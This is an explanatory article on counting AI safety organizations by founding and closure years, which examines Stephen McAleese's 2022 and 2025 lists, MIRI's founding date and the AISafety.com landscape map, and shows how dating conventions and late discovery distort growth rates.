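# Founding and closure dates of AI safety organizations as a measure of the field's growth

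## What counts as an AI safety organization, and when it begins and ends

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Hardly anyone worked on it around 2000. By 2022 about 400 people did so full time, according to *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Another way to trace this growth is to count the organizations that existed at any time, based on the year each one began and the year it closed, if it has. Organizations are easier to date than careers because most leave some record of their start, such as a registration, a launch post or a first paper.

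People want these dates mainly to compare them with other events. For example, they may ask whether new groups appeared because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 or whether the increase had already begun, and whether the groups came before or after a large donor's funding. An error of a year or two can change the answers, and a list can easily be off by that much.

AI safety organizations include nonprofits, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California; university centers, such as the former Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; and professors working with their students, such as Jacob Steinhardt's group at the University of California, Berkeley. There are also startups (Conjecture, in London), safety teams inside large AI companies (Google DeepMind has one) and, more recently, government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A nonprofit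 has a registration date, but a professor's group has no equivalent, and the founding years given for three such groups in the 2022 post are rough guesses, according to a footnote. A company's founding year can be mistaken for its safety team's because it is much easier to find.

### Foundings, closures and the active count

The active count is the number of organizations operating at a given time. One identity ties it to the dates:

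active count this year = active count last year + foundings − closures

If one year ended with 20 active organizations, and seven were founded and two closed during the next, the second year ended with 25. Any two of foundings, closures and net growth give the third, but one alone is not very informative. Four hypothetical fields illustrate this, each starting with 20 organizations and followed for four years.

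| Invented field | Foundings per year | Closures per year | Active count after four years | Organizations that ever existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 32 | 52 |

Fields A and B have the same steady number of active organizations, but B had 20 foundings and 20 closures, and possibly none of its original organizations remain. Someone who looked only at foundings per year would rank B above C, although C grew by 60 percent and B did not grow.

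The two fields differ in their closure rate, which is the number of closures divided by organization-years. An organization-year is one organization existing for one year. Field B had 20 closures in 80 organization-years (20 organizations for four years), so an organization there had a 25 percent chance of closing each year, compared with zero in Field A.

The identity holds only if the compiler treats awkward cases consistently. A spin-out, a team that leaves its host and becomes independent, adds a founding without a closure. When one group absorbs another, the compiler should record a closure and no founding. A name change should add neither.

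### When does an organization begin?

In a 1988 paper on the properties of emerging organizations, the entrepreneurship scholars Jerome Katz and William Gartner proposed that an organization has at least four: intentionality (somebody means to create it), resources, a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, and exchange with outsiders. Three researchers who announce a new institute have shown intentionality. A grant gives them resources, registration draws a legal boundary, and exchange might start with the first report that somebody else uses. Katz and Gartner warned that these properties may not become visible at the same time, so a researcher who looks for only one of them may detect an organization earlier or later than a colleague who looks for another.

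For an AI safety group the usual candidates are these:

| Event | Where the date comes from | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First work | Founders' memories, early drafts | Few outsiders can check it |
| Announcement | Launch post, press release | There may be no staff yet |
| First hire | Staff pages, job histories | Some groups never hire beyond the founders |
| Incorporation | Company or state register | A project under fiscal sponsorship (an existing charity holds its money and employs its staff) has none of its own |
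| Tax exemption | Tax authority's records | It often comes years after the work starts |
| First publication | The paper or report itself | Slow research makes a group look younger |

A published founding date can refer to any of these events. The announcement date is the day someone publicly announced the organization, and the operating date is the first day it had staff doing its work.

Sociologists have used different events to date the founding of different kinds of organizations. Ruef (2005), in *Origins of Organizations*, sorts these events into five stages: initiation, resource mobilization, legal establishment, social organization (in practice, the first hire) and operational startup. Researchers studying trade associations used the first appearance of a name, since such an association needs very little to exist. Those studying labor unions used the convention that wrote a charter,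 and those studying carmakers used the start of operations. A two-person AI safety group probably resembles a trade association more than a carmaker, which is an argument for dating it from the first public use of its name. That argument does not apply to a government institute with a budget and a building.

Ruef also surveyed 591 business ventures whose founders had all taken MBA degrees at one graduate school. The opening stage of the process contained 74 percent of the initiation events but only 18 percent of the operational ones. Only 82 percent of the ventures ever hired an employee, so a count by first hire would omit the rest. Independent startups tended to establish themselves legally sooner than ventures sponsored by a parent organization, but the sponsored ventures hired their first employee at 1.22 times the independent rate. If research groups behave at all like these businesses,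 spin-outs will look younger than independent nonprofits when dated by incorporation and older when dated by first hire.

Nonprofits are a closer comparison, and researchers have measured their delays. Levine Daniel and Andersson (2021), in *What Constitutes a New Nonprofit?*, studied 4,215 American arts organizations that had reported a founding year, an incorporation year and a tax-exemption year. On average, incorporation came 1.1 years after founding and exemption 2.0 years after. They then asked 242 people from such organizations what year theirs was "born". The answer matched the exemption year in 38 percent of cases, the reported founding year in 20 percent, the incorporation year in 12 percent and none of the three in 31 percent. So asking people from an organization when it began doesn't settle the matter either.

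Suppose that a field grows by 25 percent a year and that every group gets its exemption exactly two years after it starts work. A count based on exemption dates then runs two years behind, and at any moment it includes only 1/1.25², or 64 percent, of the organizations at work. It still gives a growth rate of 25 percent, because a constant delay shifts the whole curve later without changing its shape. Exemption dates would therefore be adequate for estimating the growth rate, but not for determining whether the wave of new organizations came before or after ChatGPT.

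Real delays vary. Among the arts groups, the gap between founding and exemption had a standard deviation of about 2.5 years, more than the average gap, and the longest gap was 16 years. If delays shrink over time, for example because later founders know the paperwork better, the exemption dates fall closer together than the founding dates, and the field seems to grow faster than it did.

Dating organizations from a late event, such as a tax exemption, also leaves out those that close early. Levine Daniel and Andersson cite a study of new nonprofit voucher schools in Milwaukee between 1991 and 2015, 70 percent of which never got beyond the nascent phase. A compiler who waits for a tax exemption records neither the founding nor the closure of any group that folds before getting one. The count of active organizations may still be nearly right, since most of these groups were gone within a year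 or two, but the closure rate is far too low. Brush, Manolova and Edelman (2008), in *Properties of emerging organizations*, avoided this problem by following people who were still trying to start a venture, and tested whether Katz and Gartner's four properties affected their chances of continuing.

### When does it end?

Closures are harder to date than foundings because founders want publicity for a launch, but hardly anyone has a reason to publicize an organization's last day. A hypothetical institute might stop hiring in 2021, publish its last paper in 2022, have its last staff contract expire in 2023 and legally dissolve in 2025. Any of these years could be recorded as its closing date. A count of organizations active at the end of 2022 would exclude the institute if closure were defined by either of the first two events, and include it if closure were defined by either of the last two.

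An organization closes when its work ends, whether or not it is legally dissolved. The end of the last staff contract is the closest marker of that date, but outsiders seldom see it. A hiring freeze is only a warning, since a group can keep working under one for years. The date of the last output can be too early, because staff may work for a long time without publishing, or too late, because journals may print papers after their authors have left. Legal dissolution may come long after the work ends, or never. An organization that has stopped working but still exists in name or law is dormant, and a register will continue to list it as active.

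Job records give a rough idea of the imbalance. AI Watch, Issa Rice's website for tracking people and organizations in the field, listed 9,061 positions when he last updated it in June 2024. About 12 percent had no known start date, and 68 percent had no known end date. Some of the positions without end dates were presumably still held, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but the difference is large.

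### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the earliest founding year in the 2022 post's table. Its case shows that the choice of event used to date an organization sometimes matters less than one would expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, started it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to speed up the development of advanced AI.

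*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding of the institute (MIRI) to 27 July 2000. Yudkowsky had published a text called "The Plan to Singularity" on 1 January of that year, and a mailing list on superintelligent AI and existential risk carried its first message on 6 February. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also gives 2000 as the founding year, the same year appears in MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, and *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, from the data company Cause IQ, lists 2000 as the year of formation. These three sources are not really independent, since MIRI supplies its own tax return and Cause IQ presents its figure among details from the tax authority. Still, the first writings, founding and legal formation all fall in the same calendar year, so an annual count is the same whichever one is used.

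What moves the date is the word "safety". In its first years the institute wanted to bring advanced AI about. Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and in 2005 the institute began to operate in Silicon Valley and concentrated on identifying and managing the risks. It took its present name in January 2013, after it had sold the old one. The next-oldest entry in the 2022 table is the Future of Humanity Institute, from 2005, followed by DeepMind with the year 2012. With just these three, the early count looks like this:

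| Date for MIRI | End of 2000 | End of 2004 | End of 2005 | End of 2012 | End of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, legal formation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2005, turn to safety | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2013, present name | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the top row, the field had one organization for five years and then doubled to two. In the middle row, it had none until 2005, when two appeared at once, so percentage growth for that year is undefined. The rows agree from the end of 2013 onward, because a disputed founding date affects the active count only for the years in dispute.

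The 2013 date is a mistake, though an easy one to make when working from current names. A compiler who had both names but didn't realize they belonged to the same organization would record a closure and a founding that never happened. The right date for measuring the organization's age is 2000, while 2005 is better for counting organizations working on AI safety. A somewhat earlier year would also be defensible for that count, because Yudkowsky's change of mind and the institute's change of work were gradual.

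An organization's size does not affect the count. MIRI counts as one organization both in its first year and in 2024, when it spent $6.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

### Whose work counts as AI safety

The number of organizations in the field depends on how AI safety is defined. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* defines it as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It leaves out AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. This definition excludes the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, but a count that included AI ethics would add it and many other organizations.

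Even people who accept the narrow definition disagree about cases. A commenter on the post objected that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, isn't focused on AI safety and that only a few of its researchers should count. The post's author kept an estimate of ten. That sort of compromise works in a count of researchers, which can include part of a staff, but a count of organizations has to include or exclude the whole organization. The author also removed two existential-risk initiatives, one at Berkeley and one at Stanford, because they seemed to have no full-time researchers. That rule is sensible for counting researchers but doubtful for counting organizations.

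The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Someone listing AI safety organizations by name might drop it at that point, but would probably keep it if they chose organizations by the work they do.

AI Watch has the loosest rule. Rice includes organizations because of their association with the AI safety communities, and explicitly doesn't judge whether they make AI safer. His site showed 155 organizations in June 2024. The staff estimates in the 2022 post cover 31 organizations, companies and professors' groups. Treating the two figures as one series would suggest a fivefold increase in about two years, but readers couldn't tell from the totals how much of it came from new organizations and how much from the looser rule.

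## The 2022 and 2025 lists of organizations by founding year

Stephen McAleese has published two lists of AI safety organizations with their founding years. He posted the first in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* on 28 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and updated it three years later in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Both posts focus more on people than organizations, but in each he also counted the organizations active each year and fitted a growth curve. The 2022 curve showed the number of technical organizations growing by about 14 percent a year, and the 2025 curve showed 24 percent.

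Most of the difference between those two figures comes from the choice of years and from groups that McAleese had not included the first time, rather than from faster growth in the field. A reader asked him for a 2026 edition, but he does not seem to have published one by early October 2026.

### How McAleese compiled them

In 2022 McAleese divided the AI safety field into technical groups, which do machine learning or conceptual research, and non-technical groups, which work on things like governance and policy. He estimated lower and upper bounds for the number of full-time researchers in each group. He considered a group's own staff page the most reliable source, followed by asking people who worked there, counting the people who wrote its publications, and LinkedIn's employee figures. He then gave 18 technical entries a founding year, counted how many existed in each year, and fitted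 an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage every year. The curve projected 40 organizations in 2029.

That forecast is slower than 14 percent growth would suggest. At that rate, the 20 organizations McAleese gave for 2022 would double in a little over five years, around the start of 2028. The fitted curve probably ran below the latest counts, as tends to happen when counts stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply. A simple exponential fit to his table gives 11 or 12 organizations for 2022, although the table itself has 18.

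For the 2025 list, McAleese searched with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool in which a language model searches the web and writes up the results. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, also shared data with him. McAleese then visited the organizations' websites. He estimated each group's staff in FTEs (full-time equivalents, where two half-time people count as one) from its team page, LinkedIn and its output, and he called the final number an intuitive guess. He also gave each technical group a research category and, if he knew of one, a closing year. He plotted the number of active organizations from 2010 to 2025, fitted new curves, and linked to the spreadsheets and the code.

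He described his search method only in the comments, after a reader asked. He did not explain in either post which event a founding year refers to. He presumably used whatever year he found on a website or in a search result. If so, the list mixes launches, incorporations and first hires.

### Why 14 percent became 24 percent

The 2025 curve starts in 2010. The 2022 curve apparently starts in 2000, with the oldest organization in the table. An ordinary regression on the logarithms of the yearly counts comes close to both published rates, which makes it possible to change one thing at a time:

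| List | Years in the fit | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2000–2022 | 13% |
| 2022 | 2010–2022 | 19% |
| 2025 | 2010–2022 | 22% |
| 2025 | 2010–2025 | 24% |

Dropping the years before 2010, when the 2022 list has only one or two organizations, raises the rate by six percentage points. Moving to the 2025 list for the same period adds about three more points, because McAleese had added organizations and changed a few dates. Only the last two points come from events after 2022. The difference between the two published rates therefore mostly reflects their different starting years, not acceleration.

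### Foundings per year

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives 70 technical organizations in its text, 67 of them active, but its table has 69 rows, 66 of them active. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where McAleese also posted the analysis, had noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese promised to delete the duplicate, and Apart now has one row with 30. He evidently corrected the staff totals in the text, which match the rows (629 FTEs, or 604 without the closed groups), but forgot to correct the number of organizations. The table's total row also still gives the old figures of 70 organizations and 645 FTEs.

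The text and the table differ more on non-technical organizations. The text gives 49 organizations and 500 FTEs, while the table has 45 and 489. The post gives no founding year for the four missing organizations, so a count by year cannot include them.

Counting the rows of both tables by founding year gives the following:

| Year | Technical foundings | Technical groups active at year's end | Non-technical foundings |
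|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2015 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2016 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 2017 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 2018 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| 2019 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 25 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 39 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 49 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 61 | 11 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 66 | 2 |

The active count for 2024 allows for three closures that McAleese recorded in that year.

The number of technical organizations founded each year jumped in 2021 and has been uneven since. Percentage growth peaked early because the field was still small. The number of active organizations rose by 56 percent in both 2021 and 2022, then by 26 percent in 2023 and 24 percent in 2024. Annual growth of 24 percent is a fair average for the whole period, but it is too low for 2021 and 2022 and too high for most of the 2010s.

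McAleese treated the non-technical groups differently. He found that a straight line fit their number well, but described the growth as about 30 percent a year. These descriptions are inconsistent because a straight line adds the same number of organizations every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. Fitted to the table, the line adds 2.8 organizations a year, which is 15 percent growth from the 19 at the end of 2020 and under 7 percent from the 43 at the end of 2024. It also gives a negative number of organizations for 2010. The 30 percent may come from compound growth, since going from one organization in 2010 to 45 in 2025 takes 29 percent a year. If so, it describes an exponential curve, and the table's jump in 2023 and 2024 looks more like exponential growth than a straight line.

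A cruder measure of the same growth is the number of researchers on Google Scholar who use the tag "AI governance". McAleese counted 45 in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. But researchers choose their own tags, and the label may simply have become more fashionable.

### Before and after ChatGPT

The increase in technical groups began before ChatGPT. The best evidence is the 2022 post, because McAleese started it when ChatGPT did not exist. Half of its 18 dated entries are from 2021 or 2022, and he remarked on how many well-known organizations were very new. (He kept editing the post until at least February 2023, so it is not a perfect snapshot of September.)

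The 2025 table supports the same conclusion. It dates nine groups to 2021 and 14 to 2022. Seven of the 14 were already in the 2022 post, including Conjecture, the Center for AI Safety and the forecasting group Epoch AI. Even if the other seven all started in December 2022, 16 technical groups began between January 2021 and ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, compared with three in 2019 and 2020 together. One of the 16 is Sam Bowman's group at New York University, which McAleese had dated to 2020 in the earlier list. Using the 2020 date changes the comparison only slightly, to 15 against four.

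ChatGPT's later effect is harder to judge. The table lists 23 technical organizations founded in 2021 and 2022 and 25 founded in 2023 and 2024, so there is no visible jump. Foundings of non-technical organizations rose from six to 18 over the same two periods. The campaign groups Pause AI and ControlAI were founded in 2023, and it seems plausible that a product used by millions of people made it easier to start a campaign about AI. But some of the increase came from governments, which founded three of the 18: the British and American institutes in 2023 and the European AI Office in 2024.

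Founding years are too coarse to settle this. Groups that started in January and December 2022 have the same date, although only the January group was certainly independent of ChatGPT. Founders also need time to raise money and hire, so some of the groups dated 2023 were probably already planned when ChatGPT came out. A date that is one year late also moves a group from 2022 to 2023. The 2025 table lists the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague as founded in 2023, but on 10 December 2022 a reader had already asked McAleese about it in a comment on the 2022 post, and he added it to the staff estimates there two months later. The correct count is therefore at most nine for 2023 and possibly 15 for 2022.

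### Groups that the first list missed

According to the 2025 table, 39 technical groups had been founded by the end of 2022. McAleese forecast that year that the number would be 40 in 2029. If the table's dates are right, the count was already only one short of his forecast.

Of those 39 groups, 16 also have a founding year in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. Another four appear there with a staff estimate but no year: GoodAI, Epoch AI, the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, and the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, which the 2025 table lists under the name of its director, Vincent Conitzer. The remaining 19 have no row of their own in the 2022 post. This is an example of late discovery, in which a later edition of a list contains organizations that, by its own dates, already existed when the earlier one came out. Thirteen of the 19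 date from 2021 or before. The other six are from 2022, and a few of them may have started after September.

Two of the 18 dated entries of 2022 are missing from the 2025 table. One is the Alignment Forum, a website for research posts, which never was an organization in the usual sense. The other is Encultured AI, a company for which McAleese recorded no closure. Leaving out the Alignment Forum, the two lists give these totals for the same years:

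| End of year | Groups in the 2022 list | Groups in the 2025 list | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 2018 | 7 | 13 | 1.9 |
| 2020 | 8 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 2021 | 11 | 25 | 2.3 |
| 2022 | 17 | 39 | 2.3 |

The comparison in the last row is slightly unfair because the 2022 list stops in September. The ratio is higher for recent years, which makes sense because a new group may have little more than a website, and it takes time to publish papers and get onto other people's lists. A newly compiled list therefore makes recent growth look slower than it was.

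McAleese already knew of some of the 19 in 2022. He mentioned MATS in a footnote and put independent researchers into an "Other" category of about 80 people, whereas in 2025 the independent researcher Stephen Byrnes has his own row. He also seems to have widened his narrow 2022 definition. The 2025 table lists companies such as Lakera under AI security, and he told a reader that the list covered misuse as well as misaligned AI. A wider definition and a better search both add older groups to a list, and the tables alone are not enough to tell these two effects apart.

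One commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* pointed out that McAleese's revisions consistently raised his earlier counts. His figure for technical researchers in 2016, for example, rose from under 50 to more than 100. If each update adds people who had already been working in the field for years, the current list must also be missing people. Based on the past revisions, the commenter estimated that the true number was 50 to 100 percent higher than the listed one. For organizations, an error of that size would mean 99 to 132 active technical groups in 2025 instead of 66.

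McAleese said he made the revisions because he had included more organizations and had changed how he calculated staff numbers for earlier years. The first reason doesn't really answer the commenter, who was describing exactly that. The change in calculation is a real answer, and it completely explains the 2016 example.

In the 2022 post he assumed that each group grew in a straight line from zero staff in its founding year to its current size. In 2025 he simply gave every group its current size for every year since it began. Google DeepMind has 30 FTEs in the table and the founding year 2010, so the model has 30 people working on AI safety there in 2010. Here is what the two assumptions do to the total for 2016, using the 2025 table both times:

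| Group | Founding year | FTEs in 2016 if size is constant | FTEs in 2016 if growth is linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 30 | 12.0 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2011 | 1 | 0.4 |
| GoodAI | 2014 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Five groups dated 2016 | 2016 | 52 | 0 |
| Total | | 108 | 25.2 |

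Applying linear growth to the 2022 list also gives about 25 people for 2016. The whole upward revision for that year therefore came from the changed assumption, and the commenter's example isn't evidence that McAleese had missed anyone. But the number of organizations, which doesn't depend on staff assumptions, still doubled for most years, so the commenter was right that the lists miss groups, though not for the reason given. It is more doubtful that the list is still 50 to 100 percent too low, because McAleese had a new search tool and Kidd's data in 2025 and may not be able to improve the list that much again.

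### Staff numbers

Assuming that each organization's staff size stayed constant also makes growth look slower than it was. Another commenter, who remembered the field in 2015, thought that at most 30 people were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high and attributed this to the assumption of constant sizes. He wrote that a model in which groups start small would be more realistic, though wrong for organizations that grow quickly and then level off.

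Growth from 108 people in 2016 to 604 in 2025 is 21 percent a year, the same as McAleese's published rate for technical staff. Starting from 25 people gives 42 percent. The true rate is probably between the two, because linear growth from zero gives the five groups no staff in their first year. McAleese's growth rate for staff fell from 28 to 21 percent even though his new estimate for 2025, 604 technical FTEs, was higher than the 484 predicted by the 2022 model. The rate fell because the new method put many more people into the early years.

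Staff numbers in McAleese's model can rise only when a new group begins, so the 21 percent isn't comparable with growth inside existing companies. A reader had compared it with capabilities research at AI companies, which seemed to be growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. OpenAI, for example, had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000.

The current staff numbers also have problems. Ben, a commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, wrote that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed far too few FTEs for CHAI, giving 10 when the real number was about 18. He also objected that McAleese was counting people who work at AI safety organizations, which leaves out many researchers, especially in universities, who work on AI safety without belonging to one. The count also includes some employees who do other work, but Ben expected the undercount to be larger.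 McAleese agreed that he was using the number of people at AI safety organizations to estimate the number working on AI safety, and said he might add an "other" category.

By contrast, the estimate was too high for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, a research center that also studies the ethics and cultural history of AI. Sean, who works there, said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs did work relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction at each non-technical organization, that he may have guessed too high, and that he could lower this one. Both rows remain unchanged in the published tables.

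These two cases also make it risky to compare staff counts between the editions. In 2022, after criticism from readers, McAleese settled on four researchers for the Leverhulme Centre. The center therefore appears to have grown sixfold in three years, while CHAI appears to have shrunk from 25 people to 10, though neither change necessarily happened.

Such headcount errors don't affect a count of organizations, because CHAI is one organization whether it has 10 people or 18. Missing groups do affect it, and Ben also complained that the list left some out, particularly Chinese groups and "responsible AI" initiatives at American universities. Only one of the 69 technical rows is clearly a Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University. Another reader thought the list was missing dozens of organizations that do at least some AI safety work. McAleese replied that he had never come across the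 ones this reader named and would work on including them.

### Doubtful dates and double entries

The founding year is often the least reliable part of a university group's entry. A professor may supervise one student on AI safety, then three, then devote the whole lab to it, and any year in that period is defensible. The 2022 list marked the dates for Jacob Steinhardt's and David Krueger's groups as rough guesses. The 2025 table still gives 2016 for both, but without the warning. It also changes the year for Bowman's group from 2020 to 2022.

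Fifteen of the 69 technical rows list a professor's group or a single researcher. Without them, the yearly foundings from 2020 to 2024 are 1, 6, 9, 10 and 14, compared with 3, 9, 14, 10 and 15 in the full table. The rise still begins in 2021, but the dip in 2023 disappears, so it is probably not worth explaining.

Using a company's founding date for its safety team affects fewer rows but can distort the growth rate more. McAleese dated Google DeepMind to 2012 in the first list and 2010 in the second, and explained in the comments that 2010 was the year the company was founded. The safety team may well be younger. For Meta, he used 2025, which can only be the date of a team, since the company is much older. If, for illustration, DeepMind's safety team had started in 2016, the growth rate for technical organizations would be 28 percent instead of 24. One date has this much effect because the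 table has only three organizations in 2010, so removing one cuts the starting count by a third. Moving a group from 2021 to 2023 would change the result much less.

Six organizations are in both the technical and the non-technical table: OpenAI, DeepMind, Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety, the UK's AI Security Institute and MIRI. Listing them twice is reasonable for counting staff, because McAleese split their staff between the tables. Epoch AI, for instance, has five technical FTEs and 20 non-technical ones. But adding the tables' 69 and 45 rows to get 114 organizations counts these six twice, so the correct total is 108.

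The technical table lists MIRI as founded in 2000 and closed in 2024, and the non-technical table lists it as an advocacy group founded in 2024. The two rows correctly describe its move from research to advocacy. In a count of the whole field, though, they add a closure and a founding for an organization that continued, as an overlooked change of name would.

The non-technical table has no column for closures. Every organization in it counts as active from its founding year to 2025, so the active count is the cumulative number of foundings and can never fall. Sean had also asked why DeepMind was included when other AI companies with policy teams were not, and McAleese promised to add more of them. OpenAI is in the table, but Anthropic and xAI are still absent.

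### Did growth flatten in 2025?

One reader thought the latest points on the technical graphs looked more like an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, than an exponential curve. McAleese replied that it was only September and the rest of the year's organizations had not been founded yet.

The drop is only partly due to the 2025 count being for an incomplete year. Five foundings in nine months would come to about seven in a full year, less than half of the 15 in 2024.

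Late discovery could explain most of the rest. McAleese's 2022 list, also made in September, included six technical groups founded that year. His 2025 list included 14 founded in 2022. If the count of five for 2025 grows by the same factor, it will reach about 12, slightly below the 2024 count and well within the usual variation between years. The factor comes from a single pair of lists, and 12 may be too high because the second list was based on a better search. Foundings may have slowed in 2025, but a list made that September would have shown a drop even if they hadn't.

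## Landscape maps, directories and yearly reviews as repeated counts

McAleese worked backward. He looked for organizations in 2025 and then found out when each had begun. The editor of a landscape map or directory records who is working in the field now, usually without founding years, and revises the entries as things change. One copy of a map therefore gives no growth rate. Two copies from different dates do, if somebody kept the older one, but the difference between them mixes changes in the field with changes in the editing:

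later entries = earlier entries + new organizations + older organizations added late − entries removed

Some groups are removed because they have closed, and others because an editor decides they never belonged there. Some closed groups stay listed because the editor hasn't noticed that they closed.

Old copies still include organizations that later closed, which is a big advantage over a list compiled in hindsight. If a group is on a map from 2023, somebody thought it was active then. A group's absence is much weaker evidence that it was inactive, because the editor may not have heard of it.

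Copies also miss short-lived groups. If someone saves a map once a year, an organization that lasts six months has a 50 percent chance of being missed, and one that lasts three months has a 75 percent chance. Leaving these groups out makes the closure rate too low, as does leaving out groups that fold before they get a tax exemption.

### The AISafety.com map

The map on AISafety.com, a website that collects resources for people in the field or trying to enter it, began in 2023 at another address. A forum user called hamish doodles announced it on 6 April that year in *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*. Another user, plex, had got the project started, and the nonprofit Nonlinear paid for it through a bounty. The map showed blogs, podcasts, YouTube channels, training programs, career advice and funders as well as research organizations. Its entries came from an open spreadsheet,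 and anyone could suggest corrections there, through a form or on Discord.

When a reader asked how the map would be funded, hamish doodles knew of no plans beyond the bounty. An abandoned map would be unreliable as a count because it would still list organizations that have closed and would miss new ones. Alignment Ecosystem Development now maintains the map and AISafety.com. *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) announced a redesigned version on 15 April 2025, with 16 categories, a searchable list of the same entries and a "graveyard" for discontinued projects.

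The maintainers had begun updating the map more regularly a few months earlier. According to *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes* (Robertson, 2025), a post of 8 January, they had until then mostly made changes as they happened to learn of them. They now planned to check the map's links every month and review all its entries every three months, besides making immediate corrections. The new schedule helps users but complicates comparisons over time, because the first thorough review is likely to find a backlog of missing and defunct groups, which would all seem to have appeared or disappeared in 2025.

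Link checks also detect a closure only if the group's website has lapsed. If a group stops operating but keeps paying for its domain, someone has to notice that nothing on the site is recent.

### Counting the entries in March 2026

On 25 March 2026 the map had 312 entries outside the graveyard. Fifty-one of them belonged to more than one category, so adding up the category totals would give 379. Counting every entry only under the first category on its card gives this breakdown:

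| Type of entry | Categories on the map | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Empirical (34), conceptual (23), strategy (19), forecasting (8) | 84 |
| Policy and campaigning | Governance (31), advocacy (16) | 47 |
| AI developers | Capabilities research (9) | 9 |
| Money | Funding (33) | 33 |
| Help for researchers and job seekers | Research support (25), career support (12) | 37 |
| Courses and fellowships | Training and education (40) | 40 |
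| Media | Blog (20), video (12), newsletter (9), podcast (6) | 47 |
| Other resources | Resource (15) | 15 |
| Total | | 312 |

The first three rows, with 140 entries, are the closest to what McAleese counted. Twelve of these entries are not organizations. Four are individual researchers or their research programs, and the other eight include a wiki, a discussion forum, a workshop and two long documents about how humanity could survive superintelligence. Removing the twelve leaves 128 organizations.

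McAleese's two tables have 108 different organizations as of September 2025. Six months of growth at 24 percent a year would bring that to 120, surprisingly close to the map's 128. Part of the agreement is probably luck, since the map includes Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two general forecasting platforms that also have questions about AI, while McAleese's tables include 15 professors' groups and single researchers.

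A broader definition that included every entry under research support and funding would raise the total to as many as 186. Some of these entries are clearly organizations, such as Constellation, a nonprofit that runs a research center, and Ashgro, a nonprofit that provides fiscal sponsorship to AI safety projects. Others are only funds or web pages belonging to a group already on the map, so the real number is lower.

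The number of entries is generally a poor guide to the number of organizations, because some organizations have several entries and others have none of their own. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with suffering caused by AI conflict, appears three times: once for itself, once for its fund and once for its fellowship. The map lists both Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, and the group he runs there. AISafety.com has six entries for itself and its pages. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, has a job board, an article, a podcast and a video channel on the map but no entry for the organization itself. Kairos has no entry either, although it runs three of the training programs.

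Listing projects separately from their hosts makes sense on a map meant to help newcomers find things, since someone looking for a fellowship doesn't care whether its host appears elsewhere. But an organization that launches a podcast and a summer program adds two entries to the map, even though no new organization has formed.

The map's purpose probably also explains why a few inactive entries remain outside the graveyard. The map describes Paul Christiano's AI alignment blog as "no longer active" but recommends its archive. Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, was last updated with a post in 2024, and Victoria Krakovna last wrote about AI on hers in 2023. These three blogs don't affect a count of organizations, but AI Safety Support may, since it was a field-building organization and now mainly hosts a long list of links. A compiler who relied on the map's sections would count it as active,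 but one who read its description might well call it dormant.

### How much has the map grown?

The earliest total for the map is 167. It comes from *Anki deck for learning the main AI safety orgs, projects, and programs*, a post in which Robertson used the map's data to make flashcards for the "key organisations, projects, and programs currently active in the field". The post probably dates from 2023, judging by its age on Robertson's forum profile.

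An increase from 167 entries to 312 in about two and a half years is growth of 28 percent a year. But Robertson's description doesn't mention blogs or podcasts, even though the map included them from the start. If the deck left out media and other resources, the comparable count for 2026 is 250, and growth falls to 18 percent a year. The map may therefore have grown faster or slower than McAleese's list of technical organizations, which grew by 24 percent a year.

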